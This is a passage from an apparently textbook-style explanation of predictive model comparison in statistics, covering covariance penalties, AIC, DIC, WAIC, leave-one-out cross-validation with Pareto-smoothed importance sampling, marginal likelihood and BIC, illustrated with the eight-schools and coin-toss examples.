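Counting parameters works for maximum likelihood, but many analysts fit models in other ways. A more general form of the penalty measures how strongly each reading pulls its own fitted value. For normal data with known noise, dividing the covariance formula for squared error by 2σ² gives the optimism of the log score:

optimism = the sum, over all readings, of cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/σᵢ²

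Here ŷᵢ is the fitted value for reading yᵢ. Efron named these corrections covariance penalties. The formula holds for any rule that turns readings into fitted values, even one with no parameters to count. For least squares with k coefficients, the sum is exactly k.

The formula applies to a compromise between the two models of the schools. Suppose an analyst decides in advance to move every school's estimate three quarters of the way towards the common average of 7.7 points, so that School A's falls from 28 to 12.8. Each school's result then has a weight of one quarter in its own fitted value, plus a small weight through the average. The covariances add up to 2.75, so the fit behaves like a model with 2.75 parameters. Its deviance is 57.3, and adding twice 2.75 gives 62.8, which is far better than 70.6 for no pooling but slightly worse than 61.4 for complete pooling. If the analyst chose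 the amount of pooling based on the results, that choice would add to the covariance.

Regression methods that shrink coefficients need similar care. The lasso, for instance, maximises the likelihood minus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *On the Consistency of the Bias Correction Term of the AIC* (2016) reports that the bias is difficult to estimate consistently for penalties of this type, and derives a new correction for a different family.

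### An average over possible datasets

Like Efron's correction, AIC estimates average predictive performance over the datasets that the same source might have produced, and a particular fit may predict better or worse than that average. With no pooling, the fitted effects always equal the results, so the model's AIC is 70.6 whatever the schools report. This is the correct average, because each new result would differ from its forecast by two independent errors, one in the old result and one in the new. But if the true effect were 7.7 points in every school, the forecasts from these particular results would have an average deviance of 67.3, because the results happened to lie closer together than usual.

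For a fair coin, we can list every case. The table gives the gap between the fitted model's score on ten tosses and its expected score on ten new tosses. AIC always deducts 1 to correct for this gap.

| Result of ten tosses | Share of datasets | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 24.6% | 0 |
| 6 heads or 6 tails | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| 7 heads or 7 tails | 23.4% | 1.69 |
| 8 heads or 8 tails | 8.8% | 4.16 |
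| 9 heads or 9 tails | 2.0% | 8.79 |
| 10 heads or 10 tails | 0.2% | infinite |

Leaving out the last row, the average gap is 1.10, which is close to AIC's penalty even with only ten tosses. But the penalty is too large for ordinary results and too small for unusual ones. It falls furthest short for results of eight or more heads, which are also the results for which AIC prefers the estimated chance to the fair coin. The last row shows that the argument is approximate. After ten heads the fitted forecast gives tails no chance, so strictly the average gap is infinite.

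AIC also varies from sample to sample. For linear models with known noise, Maier gives the exact variance, which on the deviance scale is 2(n − k) for a model that contains the truth. With 1,000 readings and a few parameters, the standard deviation is about 45. Most of this variation cancels when an analyst subtracts one AIC from another, because the same noisy readings affect every fit. If two models both contain the truth and the larger adds one parameter to the smaller, the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.4.

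The AIC difference varies more from sample to sample when the extra parameter captures a real effect. If the effect is three times its standard error, AIC favours the larger model by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Another sample of the same size could therefore easily give a difference of 2 or 14.

### When the count fails

The expansion around a peak works only if the peak lies inside the allowed range. Suppose a single normal reading has known noise and its true value cannot be negative. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reading itself if positive, and zero otherwise. If the true value is zero, half of all readings are negative, and for these the estimate stays at zero regardless of the noise. The covariance formula then gives a penalty of ½. The penalty is 0.84 if the true value is one standard error above zero, and it approaches 1 further from the boundary. Gelman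 and colleagues describe a similar effect in Bayesian fits, where the effective number of parameters near such a boundary is also about half. Variances and mixing proportions often lie near a boundary.

The approximation may fail when each parameter has few data. The coin model with a separate chance for each toss has an estimated score of −10, but its expected score on new tosses is minus infinity unless the coin always lands the same way. The penalty is exact for the schools model without pooling, which also has one data point per parameter, because the noise is normal with known variance and so the log-likelihood is a parabola.

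The argument also fails for mixture models, for a different reason. Suppose a model describes people's heights as a mixture of two normal groups, but there is only one group. If the two groups in the model have the same mean and spread, changing the mixing proportion doesn't change the predictions. The log-likelihood is then flat in that direction, but the expansion needs curvature. As a result, the difference between the model's score and its best possible score no longer has the distribution that makes k the right correction.

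In a hierarchical model, it is unclear how many parameters to count. For the schools, such a model assumes that the eight true effects come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation τ. That makes ten quantities, but the eight effects are not free, because the distribution pulls them towards each other. Gelman and colleagues leave AIC blank for this model, since maximum likelihood makes no sense for it. The density has no maximum over all ten quantities, because it grows without limit when every effect equals μ and τ shrinks towards zero.

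An analyst can avoid this by averaging over the eight effects, which leaves only μ and τ to estimate. For these data the best value of τ is zero, so the fit is the same as with complete pooling, and AIC is 59.4 + 4 = 63.4. Because τ is at its boundary, the penalty is probably too large. This AIC also applies to results from new schools drawn from the same distribution, whereas 61.4 and 70.6 apply to new results from the same eight schools. For new results from the same schools, the penalty depends on how strongly the data pull the eight effects together, which cannot be determined from the number of parameters.

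## Estimating predictive accuracy for Bayesian fits: DIC, WAIC and leave-one-out

A Bayesian fit needs a penalty that a count of parameters cannot supply, because the prior stops the parameters from adapting fully to the data. Suppose n readings scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the mean is a normal distribution centred on μ with variance 1/m. It has the same influence as m extra readings that average μ, so the posterior mean is

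(mμ + nȳ)/(m + n)

where ȳ is the average of the real readings. Each reading has weight 1/(m + n) in the fitted value, instead of 1/n. Adding up these weights, as the covariance formula requires, gives a penalty of

n/(m + n)

This penalty is the model's *effective number of parameters*. With a flat prior, m is zero and the penalty is 1, as in AIC. A prior worth as much as the data halves the penalty, and a very tight prior brings it close to zero because the data barely change the estimate. The prior's effect fades as data accumulate. A prior worth ten readings cuts the penalty to 0.5 with ten real readings, but only to 0.99 with 1,000.

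A tight prior helps only if it is roughly right. With ten readings and a prior worth ten readings, the penalty is 0.5 lower than with a flat prior. But if the readings average one standard deviation away from the prior's centre, the fit is 1.25 worse.

In a hierarchical model of the eight schools, the strength of the prior depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across schools. If τ is known, each school's result has weight τ²/(τ² + σ²) in its own estimate, where σ is the school's standard error. For τ = 10 this is 0.31 for School A and 0.55 for the more precise School E. Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, sum these weights and add a small term for the common mean. Their formula gives 2.1 effective parameters for τ = 5 and 3.8 for τ = 10. The effective number falls to 1 when τ is zero, which is complete pooling,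 and approaches 8 as τ grows. In practice τ is unknown, so analysts estimate the effective number from posterior draws.

### Scoring the averaged forecast

A Bayesian forecast averages over the posterior, so its score on the data in hand should do the same. The *log pointwise predictive density*, or lppd, is

lppd = Σᵢ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

where θ₁ to θ_S are draws from the posterior, often 4,000 of them. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the averaged forecast gives to one data point.

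For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, a flat prior on the chance of heads works like one extra head and one extra tail, so the forecast is 8/12, or 0.667, instead of 0.7. Its lppd is −6.13, slightly below the maximum-likelihood score of −6.11. If the coin is really fair, the Bayesian forecast has an expected total score of −7.52 on ten new tosses, compared with −7.80 for the maximum-likelihood forecast, so even a flat prior reduces overfitting here.

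On average, the lppd still overestimates the score on new data. The word "underestimate" in one passage of the 2013 preprint by Gelman and colleagues is a misprint. They correctly call the lppd an overestimate later in the paper, as do Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016) in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*.

The optimism of the lppd differs slightly from that of a fit with one best value. For n normal readings with known noise and a flat prior on the mean, it is n/(n + 1), or 0.91 for ten readings, compared with 1 for the single-value fit. It is smaller because averaging over the posterior widens the forecast, which lowers the score on the data used for fitting.

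### DIC

Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed the *deviance information criterion*, or DIC, for hierarchical models in which nobody can say how many parameters to count. It became popular partly because the widely used program BUGS included it. In log-score units the estimate is

log p(y | θ̄) − p_DIC

where θ̄ is the posterior mean of the parameters, and

p_DIC = 2 [ log p(y | θ̄) − (1/S) Σₛ log p(y | θₛ) ]

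The analyst computes the log-likelihood of the whole dataset at each posterior draw, averages these values, and compares the average with the log-likelihood at the average parameter value. Multiplying the estimate of predictive accuracy by minus two gives DIC.

The factor of two comes from the same parabola that Akaike used. With plenty of data and a weak prior, the log-likelihood at a posterior draw is on average ½ per parameter below its peak, so doubling the drop gives the number of parameters. In the election regression, the log-likelihood is −40.3 at its peak and averages −42.0 over the posterior. The drop of 1.7 is close to the 1.5 expected for three parameters.

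For the coin, the log-likelihood is −6.13 at the posterior mean of 0.667 and averages −6.55 over the posterior, so p_DIC is 0.83 and the estimated score is −6.96.

DIC depends on how the analyst parameterizes the model. The analyst could use the log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), instead of the chance of heads θ. The model, prior and forecasts stay the same, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives a chance of 0.681 instead of 0.667, which changes the estimated score to −6.98. The difference is small here but can be larger when the posterior is strongly skewed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the posterior median would avoid it for a single parameter.

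The effective number of parameters can even be negative. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an example with one observation, y = 0, from a Cauchy distribution with density proportional to 1/(1 + (y − θ)²). The prior probability is 1/11 for θ = 0 and 10/11 for θ = 3. The observation is ten times as probable under θ = 0, so each value has posterior probability one half. The posterior mean is 1.5, which has prior probability zero. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood is 0 at θ = 0 and −2.30 at θ = 3, for an average of −1.15. At the posterior mean it is −1.18, which is lower than the average, so p_DIC is −0.05.

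In Spiegelhalter and colleagues' experience, a negative effective number of parameters indicates either a serious conflict between prior and data or a posterior poorly summarised by its mean, such as one with two equal peaks. The number cannot be negative if the log-likelihood is concave. Another version of DIC estimates it as twice the variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior draws, which is never negative but is less stable numerically.

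DIC has two other weaknesses even when its effective parameter count is sensible. It estimates how well the forecast from the posterior mean will do, although a Bayesian analyst would normally average forecasts over the posterior. Like AIC, it also relies on the model being a reasonable description of the data.

### WAIC

Sumio Watanabe introduced a criterion in 2010 that needs no single best value. He called it the widely applicable information criterion, and others call it the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, or WAIC. In log-score units the estimate is

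lppd − p_WAIC

with

p_WAIC = Σᵢ varₛ [ log p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

To compute the WAIC penalty, the software calculates the variance of each data point's log probability across the posterior draws, then adds up these variances. A point has a large variance if plausible parameter values give it very different probabilities. Such a point also has a strong influence on the fit.

For the coin, the variance is 0.046 for each of the seven heads and 0.197 for each of the three tails. The total penalty is 0.91, and the estimated score is −7.05. Writing the model in terms of log odds would not change the score, because WAIC uses only the probabilities that the draws assign to the data. The penalty cannot be negative. WAIC works for singular models, in which different parameter values give the same predictions.

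Gelman and colleagues also describe a version of WAIC whose penalty is twice the gap between the lppd and the average log-likelihood. They recommend the variance version because it is usually closer to leave-one-out. Vehtari and colleagues warn that WAIC becomes unreliable if the variance for any single data point exceeds about 0.4, a limit they found by simulation.

### Leaving out one point at a time

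*Leave-one-out cross-validation* estimates predictive accuracy directly. The analyst removes one data point, fits the model to the rest, and records the log score of the model's forecast for the removed point. The analyst repeats this for every point and adds up the scores. No penalty is necessary, because each forecast comes from a fit that did not use the point it predicts.

If we leave out one of the coin's seven heads, the other nine tosses contain six heads, and the flat prior gives a forecast of 7/11 for heads. If we leave out one of the three tails, the forecast for tails is 3/11. The total is

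7 log(7/11) + 3 log(3/11) = −7.06

The leave-one-out estimate is 0.93 below the lppd, so the effective number of parameters is 0.93. The fair coin's log score of −6.93 is still slightly better than the flat-prior model's estimate under DIC, WAIC and leave-one-out.

In 1977 Mervyn Stone showed that, for maximum-likelihood fits, leave-one-out and AIC agree in large samples. If the model does not include the true distribution, leave-one-out matches Takeuchi's criterion instead. For seven heads in ten tosses, leave-one-out applied to the maximum-likelihood forecast implies a penalty of 1.24, compared with AIC's 1. For 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, it implies 1.002.

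Watanabe proved a similar result for WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out. Vehtari and colleagues expand both as series to explain where they differ in small samples. For each point, WAIC's penalty is the variance of the point's log probability over the posterior. The leave-one-out penalty starts with the same variance and adds terms that grow when a few plausible parameter values make the point very improbable. Because WAIC omits these terms, its estimate stays too close to the lppd when they are large. For the coin, they add only 0.01.

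Leave-one-out has a small bias in the other direction, because each fit uses n − 1 points instead of n. With ten normal readings, known noise and a flat prior, its estimate is too low by 0.05 on average, and WAIC's by 0.04. A correction exists, but analysts rarely use it. The K-fold method can divide the data into ten parts and leave out one part at a time, which takes only ten fits, though each uses a tenth less data.

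### An election regression

Gelman and colleagues compare the methods on their election regression. For leave-one-out they fitted the model 15 times, once without each election.

| Method | Fit to the data | Penalty | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −40.3 | 3 | −43.3 |
| DIC | −40.5 | 3.0 | −43.5 |
| WAIC, mean version | −40.9 | 2.2 | −43.1 |
| WAIC, variance version | −40.9 | 2.7 | −43.6 |
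| Leave-one-out | −40.9 | 2.9 | −43.8 |

The estimates differ by at most 0.7. The WAIC penalties are smaller than AIC's, but they are subtracted from a lower fit. AICc's estimate of −44.4 is lower partly because it is for the maximum-likelihood forecast, which is overconfident, whereas the Bayesian forecast is wider.

### Groups and future blocks

Leave-one-out can be misleading if data points depend on each other. In a time series, the points on either side of a left-out point may almost determine it, so predicting it is much easier than forecasting the future. An analyst who wants forecasts can instead fit the model to the past, score the next observation, add it to the data, and repeat. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, do this with American economic data. They first fit to the quarters through 1969, then score each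 of the next 200 quarters using only earlier ones.

If dependence extends only a few steps, the analyst can leave out each test point and a block around it. WAIC has no equivalent adjustment because it requires data that divide into separate points. Gelman and colleagues treat their 15 elections as independent, so their leave-one-out forecast for 1952 uses later elections.

When the data include repeated measurements on the same patients and the aim is to predict new patients, the analyst should leave out all of a patient's measurements together. The forecast for that patient then depends only on population estimates from the other patients' data.

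### Avoiding the refits

Fitting a model once for every data point is slow, but draws from the full posterior already contain most of the necessary information. Removing point i from the data divides the posterior by p(yᵢ | θ), up to a constant. So instead of refitting, software can give each draw a weight of 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ), a technique called *importance sampling*. The estimated probability of the missing point is then

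1 / [ (1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

For one of the coin's heads, the posterior average of 1/θ is exactly 11/7, so the formula gives 7/11, as refitting did.

The method's weakness is that a few draws can dominate the average, because a draw that makes the left-out point very improbable gets an enormous weight. Vehtari and colleagues therefore smooth the largest weights. For each data point, they fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for long tails, to the largest fifth of the weights. They then replace those weights with the values expected from the fitted distribution and cap any that remain extreme. The newer version fits the distribution to fewer weights, about 190 out of 4,000.

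The shape parameter of the fitted tail, k, also indicates when the estimate is unreliable. Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly as draws accumulate. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists. Above 1, the mean does not exist either. In practice, Vehtari and colleagues found good results up to about 0.7. Beyond that, they recommend refitting without the point, using K-fold cross-validation, or choosing a model less sensitive to unusual data.

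For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the theoretical value of k is 1/8 when we leave out a head and 1/4 when we leave out a tail. With nine heads and one tail, k is 1/2 for the lone tail, because the posterior includes many draws in which tails are very unlikely. The weights for that toss have infinite variance.

### When the computation can be trusted

Until recently, researchers tested these shortcuts by comparing them with full refits. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2026) shows that refits can also be wrong. Vehtari and Bockting tried several methods on up to 37 combinations of model and data, repeating each computation 100 times with 4,000 draws. For most combinations, their reference was a new method, the *CV bridge*, which combines the draws from the refits with those from the fit to all the data.

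Refits were accurate when the model suited the data and no point or group had an extreme influence. In 18 of the 19 combinations that met these conditions, the typical error was below 1 log-score unit. The largest errors came from other combinations. When the model's predictions were too narrow for some data points, the total score was too low by 17 units in one case and 78 in another. When the analyst left out whole groups with up to 120 observations, it was too low by about 48 units. Small errors could also add up, reaching 5 units over 316 groups.

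These errors all have the same sign because of the logarithm. A refit estimates the probability of the missing point by averaging over draws, and this average is right on average. But the logarithm penalises a low estimate more than it rewards an equally high one, so the log score is too low on average. Gustafsson and Villani give the size of the bias, when it is small, as approximately

−Var(p̂) / (2p²)

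where p is the true probability, or density, of the missing point and p̂ is its estimate. For an outlier p is tiny, and a few rare draws supply most of the average, so the variance is large relative to p².

Importance sampling tends to err in the opposite direction, because it averages the reciprocal of the probability. For a Poisson model of cockroach counts, Vehtari and Bockting found that refitting gave an estimate 17 units too low and importance sampling gave one 21 units too high. With a negative binomial model, which allows the counts to vary more, every method's estimate was within about 1 unit of the correct value. They suggest that an analyst who already knows of a better model has little reason to compute a poor model's score accurately.

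In Vehtari and Bockting's tests, importance sampling was accurate when k was at most 0.7 for every data point. Some results above that limit were also accurate, but the error was usually far larger than the estimated uncertainty suggested. In one case the predicted bias was about 10 units and the actual bias was 249. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the failure rates in these tests do not show how often the methods fail in ordinary work. They recommend starting with importance sampling and using methods that need more computation only if its diagnostics indicate a problem.

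Gustafsson and Villani show that such errors can change an analyst's decision. They used the log score to choose how strongly the prior should shrink the coefficients of an economic model that predicts output growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Across five repetitions with refits, the best setting ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. Much of this variation came from the third quarter of 1980, when the interest rate fell unexpectedly. Even with 20,000 draws per fit, estimates of that quarter's score could differ by 4 to 5 units.

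Their remedy is to estimate the probability of a missing point by dividing the marginal likelihood of the data with the point by the marginal likelihood of the data without it. With this method, the five repetitions chose 0.50 once and 0.55 four times. The method needs accurate estimates of the marginal likelihood, which can be hard to obtain for large models. Replacing the model's normal noise with a longer-tailed distribution also made the refits more stable.

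They report a similar problem for 35 Scottish hill races, where two models predicted finishing time from distance and climb. The models differed only in how tightly the prior restricted the coefficients. Importance sampling flagged about 2.4 races per run. When they refitted the models for those races, the ranges of the two models' scores overlapped, so the random seed could determine which model scored better. The marginal-likelihood method separated the two models clearly.

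Importance sampling works poorly for hierarchical models when groups are small. If a group has only one observation, removing it leaves no direct information about that group, so the group's effect returns to its prior. Draws from the full posterior may include few values across the prior's range. *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (Bindoff, 2026) tested a remedy that integrates over the group's effect instead of relying on draws of it. In one count dataset, importance sampling failed for 97 observations and favoured the more complex of two models by 4.9 standard errors. An exact analysis put the difference at 1.0 standard errors, and Bindoff's method reproduced that result without the 82 minutes of refitting that the exact analysis required.

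Vehtari and Bockting also found that when they left out whole groups, averaging over group effects reduced importance sampling's errors from 7 to 340 units to 0.38 or less, with one exception. But the averaging can introduce an error that the usual diagnostics miss. On one dataset, a numerical method of the kind Bindoff uses gave scores 4.5 to 7 units too low, although the diagnostics looked normal. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation on a finer grid.

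### Predicting the same schools or new ones

The eight schools example shows why the choice of method can matter even when the computation is accurate. Gelman and colleagues fitted all three models, with flat priors on the mean and τ in the hierarchical one. The table gives their estimated scores, converted from deviances, with the effective number of parameters in brackets.

| Method | No pooling | Complete pooling | Hierarchical model |
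|---|---|---|---|
| DIC | −35.3 (8.0) | −30.7 (1.0) | −31.5 (2.8) |
| WAIC | −34.1 (4.0) | −30.6 (0.7) | −30.9 (1.3) |
| Leave-one-out | undefined | −30.4 (0.5) | −31.4 (1.8) |

The exact leave-one-out score for complete pooling is −30.6, with 0.7 effective parameters, so the published −30.4 is slightly too high. The correction does not change the order of the models.

Complete pooling has the best estimated predictive accuracy under every method, with the hierarchical model close behind. Gelman and colleagues still prefer the hierarchical model because they do not believe that coaching had exactly the same effect in every school. Under complete pooling, there would be no reason to think that School A's programme, with an estimated gain of 28 points, worked better than School C's, with −3. The two models differ by less than 1 unit, and we would need the standard error of the difference to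 judge whether it is meaningful.

With no pooling, WAIC's penalty is half of DIC's because they score different forecasts. DIC uses a forecast centred on each school's result, with only the known scatter around it. WAIC uses the averaged forecast, which also allows for uncertainty about the school's true effect and so has twice the variance. If each school repeated its experiment, the averaged forecast would score 1.2 higher on average, which is the difference between WAIC's estimate of −34.1 and DIC's of −35.3.

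Leave-one-out is undefined for this model, because the prior is flat and the other seven schools carry no information about the one left out. Giving each effect a very wide normal prior would make the score finite but arbitrary, since each tenfold increase in the prior's width would lower the total by about 18 units.

WAIC and DIC remain defined because, as Gelman and colleagues computed them, they estimate how well the model would predict new results from the same eight schools, using each school's own result. Leaving out a school's only result means predicting for a school with no data. For the hierarchical model, the leave-one-out estimate is therefore lower than WAIC's, −31.4 against −30.9.

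An analyst can also choose directly whether to predict the same schools or new ones. Suppose τ is known to be 10 points. To predict the same schools, the analyst scores each result under that school's own effect, and the penalty, which is the effective number of parameters, is 3.8. To predict new schools, the analyst treats each result as a draw from the whole population, with variance τ² + σ². Only the population mean is estimated from the data, so the penalty is 1. Using posterior means, the fit is −28.2 for the same schools and −30.9 for new ones. Subtracting the penalties gives scores of −32.0 and −31.9. They are close because these eight results vary less than expected for τ = 10. If the true effects did vary that much, predictions for the same schools would score about 0.8 better on average.

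Spiegelhalter and colleagues call this choice the model's *focus*, and point out that a hierarchical model has no unique complexity until the analyst chooses one. Merkle (2026), in *Nuances of Information Criteria for Bayesian Psychometric Models*, finds that researchers often overlook this choice. Psychologists, for example, fit models in which each person has an unobserved ability or trait. Criteria that treat these traits as parameters estimate predictive accuracy for the same people, and tend to favour more complex models. Researchers usually want to know the accuracy for new people, which they can estimate with criteria that average over the traits. These criteria also vary less from one set of draws to another.

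Software packages differ in how they treat individual traits when computing these criteria. According to Merkle, brms includes the traits, while blavaan averages over them. Mplus often averages over them but includes them for some complex models. An analyst who compares results from different packages may therefore be comparing criteria that measure different things. Merkle suggests checking the effective number of parameters. If it is close to the number of parameters in a classical analysis, the software has probably averaged over the traits, and if it is close to the number of observations, it has probably included them.

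## Averaging the fit over the prior: marginal likelihood and BIC

DIC, WAIC and leave-one-out all score a model after it has learned from data. The *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence, scores a model as it stood before any data arrived. It is the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the prior. Software could approximate the integral by drawing many values of θ from the prior, computing the probability that each value gives to all the data together, and averaging those probabilities.

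The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying it by someone's prior odds on the two models gives the odds they should hold after seeing the data. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, a flat prior on the chance of heads gives a marginal likelihood of 1/1320. The fair-coin model has no parameters to average over, so its marginal likelihood is its likelihood, 1/1024. The Bayes factor is 1.29 in favour of the fair coin, so a person who started at even odds would be 56% confident that the coin is fair.

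The simpler model came out ahead here without an explicit penalty. Wrinch and Jeffreys had explicitly built a preference for simple laws into the prior odds. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026), a review of Bayesian arguments for simplicity in physics, dates the discovery that the calculation itself penalizes complexity, even without such a prior, to around 1980. The physicist Edwin Jaynes worked it out in 1979, and a year later the statisticians Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter described the Bayes factor as a "fully automatic" razor.

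### A fixed amount of probability

The probabilities that a model gives to all possible datasets must add up to one. A flexible model can produce many kinds of data, so it gives less probability to each. MacKay (2003), *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates this with a much-copied diagram. Possible datasets lie along the horizontal axis, and the height of each curve is the probability that a model gives them. The simple model's curve is tall and narrow, and the complex model's is low and wide. The simple model gives the data more probability if they fall near its peak, and the complex model does if they fall further out. The diagram was schematic, but Murray and Ghahramani (2005), *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, later computed a real version for a toy problem.

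The coin allows an exact version. With a flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable.

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, flat prior | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7 for the fair coin |
| 4 or 6, each | 20.5% | 9.1% | 2.3 for the fair coin |
| 3 or 7, each | 11.7% | 9.1% | 1.3 for the fair coin |
| 2 or 8, each | 4.4% | 9.1% | 2.1 for a bias |
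| 1 or 9, each | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.3 for a bias |
| 0 or 10, each | 0.1% | 9.1% | 93 for a bias |

Ten tosses can favour the fair coin by a factor of at most 2.7, but they can favour a biased coin by a factor of up to 93. Results that both models allow favour the simple model only modestly, whereas results that it makes very unlikely count heavily against it.

The same reasoning applies to scientific theories. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, retell how early twentieth-century astronomers tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. An undiscovered planet or a cloud of debris could have accounted for many different orbits. General relativity predicted only one, close to the observed orbit, so its marginal likelihood is much higher.

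The marginal likelihood does not penalize a model simply for having more parameters. The saturated coin model has a separate chance of heads for each of the ten tosses. With a flat prior on each chance, every toss has an average probability of one half, so the marginal likelihood is 1/1024, the same as for the fair coin, which has no parameters. The two are equal because the models made identical predictions before the tosses. AIC, by contrast, deducted ten units from the saturated model.

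### Ten forecasts in a row

By the rules of probability, the chance of a whole dataset is the chance of the first point, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor of the marginal likelihood is the probability the model assigns to one data point, conditioned on only the earlier ones. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of the log scores of these forecasts.

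The flat prior again counts as one extra head and one extra tail. Suppose the coin landed H, H, T, H, H, T, H, H, T, H. The forecasts gave these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5, 4/6, 2/7, 5/8, 6/9, 3/10 and 7/11. Their product is 1/1320, and would be the same for any other order of seven heads and three tails.

The total log score is −7.19. The best-fitting chance of heads, 0.7, scores −6.11 on the same tosses because it was chosen after seeing all of them. The difference of 1.08 is the score lost by having to learn the bias along the way. A fair-coin forecaster has nothing to learn and avoids this loss, but if the coin were biased, its wrong probability would keep lowering its score.

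Fowlie applies this interpretation to an example from Jeffreys, a ball falling under gravity. A quadratic law gives the distance fallen in terms of the starting speed and a constant acceleration, and a cubic law adds a third parameter. The first measurement favours the quadratic law by a factor of 1.2, and the second by a further factor of 2.9. These two measurements nearly fix the quadratic law's two parameters, so it forecasts the third sharply, while the cubic law still allows a wide range. The third measurement therefore favours the quadratic law by a factor of about 18. By the fourth, both laws forecast well and the factor is only about 2. The product of the four factors is about 120, and most of it comes from the third measurement.

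### The Occam factor

Dividing the marginal likelihood by the likelihood at the best-fitting value leaves a number below one, the *Occam factor*:

marginal likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

For the coin, 0.000758 = 0.00222 × 0.34. The logarithm of 0.34 is −1.08, the same cost of learning as before.

If the prior is spread evenly over a range and the data narrow the plausible values to a small part of it, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, because only that part contributes much to the average. The coin's prior has a width of 1. Its posterior is close to a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.145, and a rectangle with the same height and area as that curve is 0.36 wide. This gives a ratio of 0.36, close to the exact factor of 0.34.

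With several parameters, the factors multiply when the data bear on each parameter separately. A parameter that the data don't constrain has a posterior as wide as its prior, so its factor is one and it adds no penalty. AIC would still deduct one unit for it. The penalty is large when the data confine a parameter to a small part of the range its prior allowed.

An exact version of the split uses the posterior average of the log-likelihood in place of the best fit:

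log p(y) = average log-likelihood over the posterior − KL(posterior, prior)

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the data have moved the model from its prior. For the coin, the two terms are −6.55 and 0.64.

### From the Occam factor to BIC

For most models nobody can solve the integral exactly. In 1978 the statistician Gideon Schwarz published an approximation, now known as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), that needs only the maximised likelihood, the number of parameters k and the number of data points n. The usual derivation uses the *Laplace approximation*.

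1. Near its peak, the logarithm of likelihood times prior is close to a parabola, so likelihood times prior itself is close to a normal curve. The area under a normal curve is its height multiplied by √(2π/A), where A is the curvature of the parabola. With k parameters, A becomes a matrix with determinant |A|, and

   log p(y) ≈ log p(y | θ̂) + log p(θ̂) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log |A|

   where θ̂ is the value at the peak.

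2. The curvature comes almost entirely from the likelihood, and each data point adds to it. So A is about n times the average curvature per point, I, and ½ log |A| is about (k/2) log n + ½ log |I|.

3. As n grows, the fit and (k/2) log n grow with it, while the other terms stay about the same size. Drop them, and replace θ̂ with the maximum-likelihood value:

   log p(y) ≈ maximised log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

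On the deviance scale, BIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + k log n.

For the coin, step 1 gives −6.11 + 0 + 0.92 − 1.93 = −7.12, close to the exact −7.19. The prior term is zero because a flat prior on a range of length one has density one. Step 3 drops the 0.92 and 0.78 of the 1.93, leaving a penalty of ½ log 10, or 1.15, and a score of −7.26. The Bayes factor in favor of the fair coin is then 1.39 instead of the exact 1.29.

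The dropped terms do not shrink with more data. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, BIC implies a Bayes factor of 14.2 for the fair coin, still about 25% above the exact figure of 11.4. The error becomes unimportant only relative to the terms that grow, so 25% hardly matters if the Bayes factor is in the millions.

BIC has an implicit prior. The terms it drops add up to exactly zero if the prior is a normal distribution centred on the fitted value and as informative as one average data point. An analyst whose actual prior is much wider or narrower should expect the exact marginal likelihood to differ from the BIC approximation.

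BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does once there are eight or more data points. The choice between them depends on whether the analyst wants to forecast accurately or identify the true model. For the 168 monthly polio counts, BIC's penalty is 2.56 per parameter. Temperature raised the log score by 6.0, so the seven-parameter model still scores best.

In other cases the right value of n is unclear. The schools data consist of eight estimates, which suggests n = 8 and a penalty of ½ log 8, or 1.04, per parameter. But in step 2 we assumed that every data point adds information about every parameter, and we would learn nothing about School A's own effect from a ninth school, as we would from more pupils in School A. If we counted pupils instead and there were 500 in all, the penalty would be 3.11 per parameter. BIC favours complete pooling by a factor of about 140 with n = 8, and by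 about 270 million with n = 500.

Lotfi and colleagues call BIC crude because it ignores both the prior and how far the posterior has narrowed. They say the fit term tends to dominate in practice, so BIC can prefer models with too few constraints. The Laplace approximation accounts for only one peak, which they demonstrate with a single reading centred on sin(w), where w has a flat prior between −α and α. Because the sine repeats, widening the range adds new peaks as fast as it adds bad values, and the true marginal likelihood stays about constant. The Laplace estimate keeps falling as α grows. Like Akaike's argument, the Laplace derivation fails when the log-likelihood is flat in some direction.

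### Eight schools and the width of the prior

The priors for the schools have been flat so far, but a flat prior over an unlimited range does not give a well-defined marginal likelihood. Its density does not integrate to one, so it can be multiplied by any constant, which changes the marginal likelihood but not the posterior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such priors are acceptable for estimating parameters if the posterior is proper, but not for Bayes factors.

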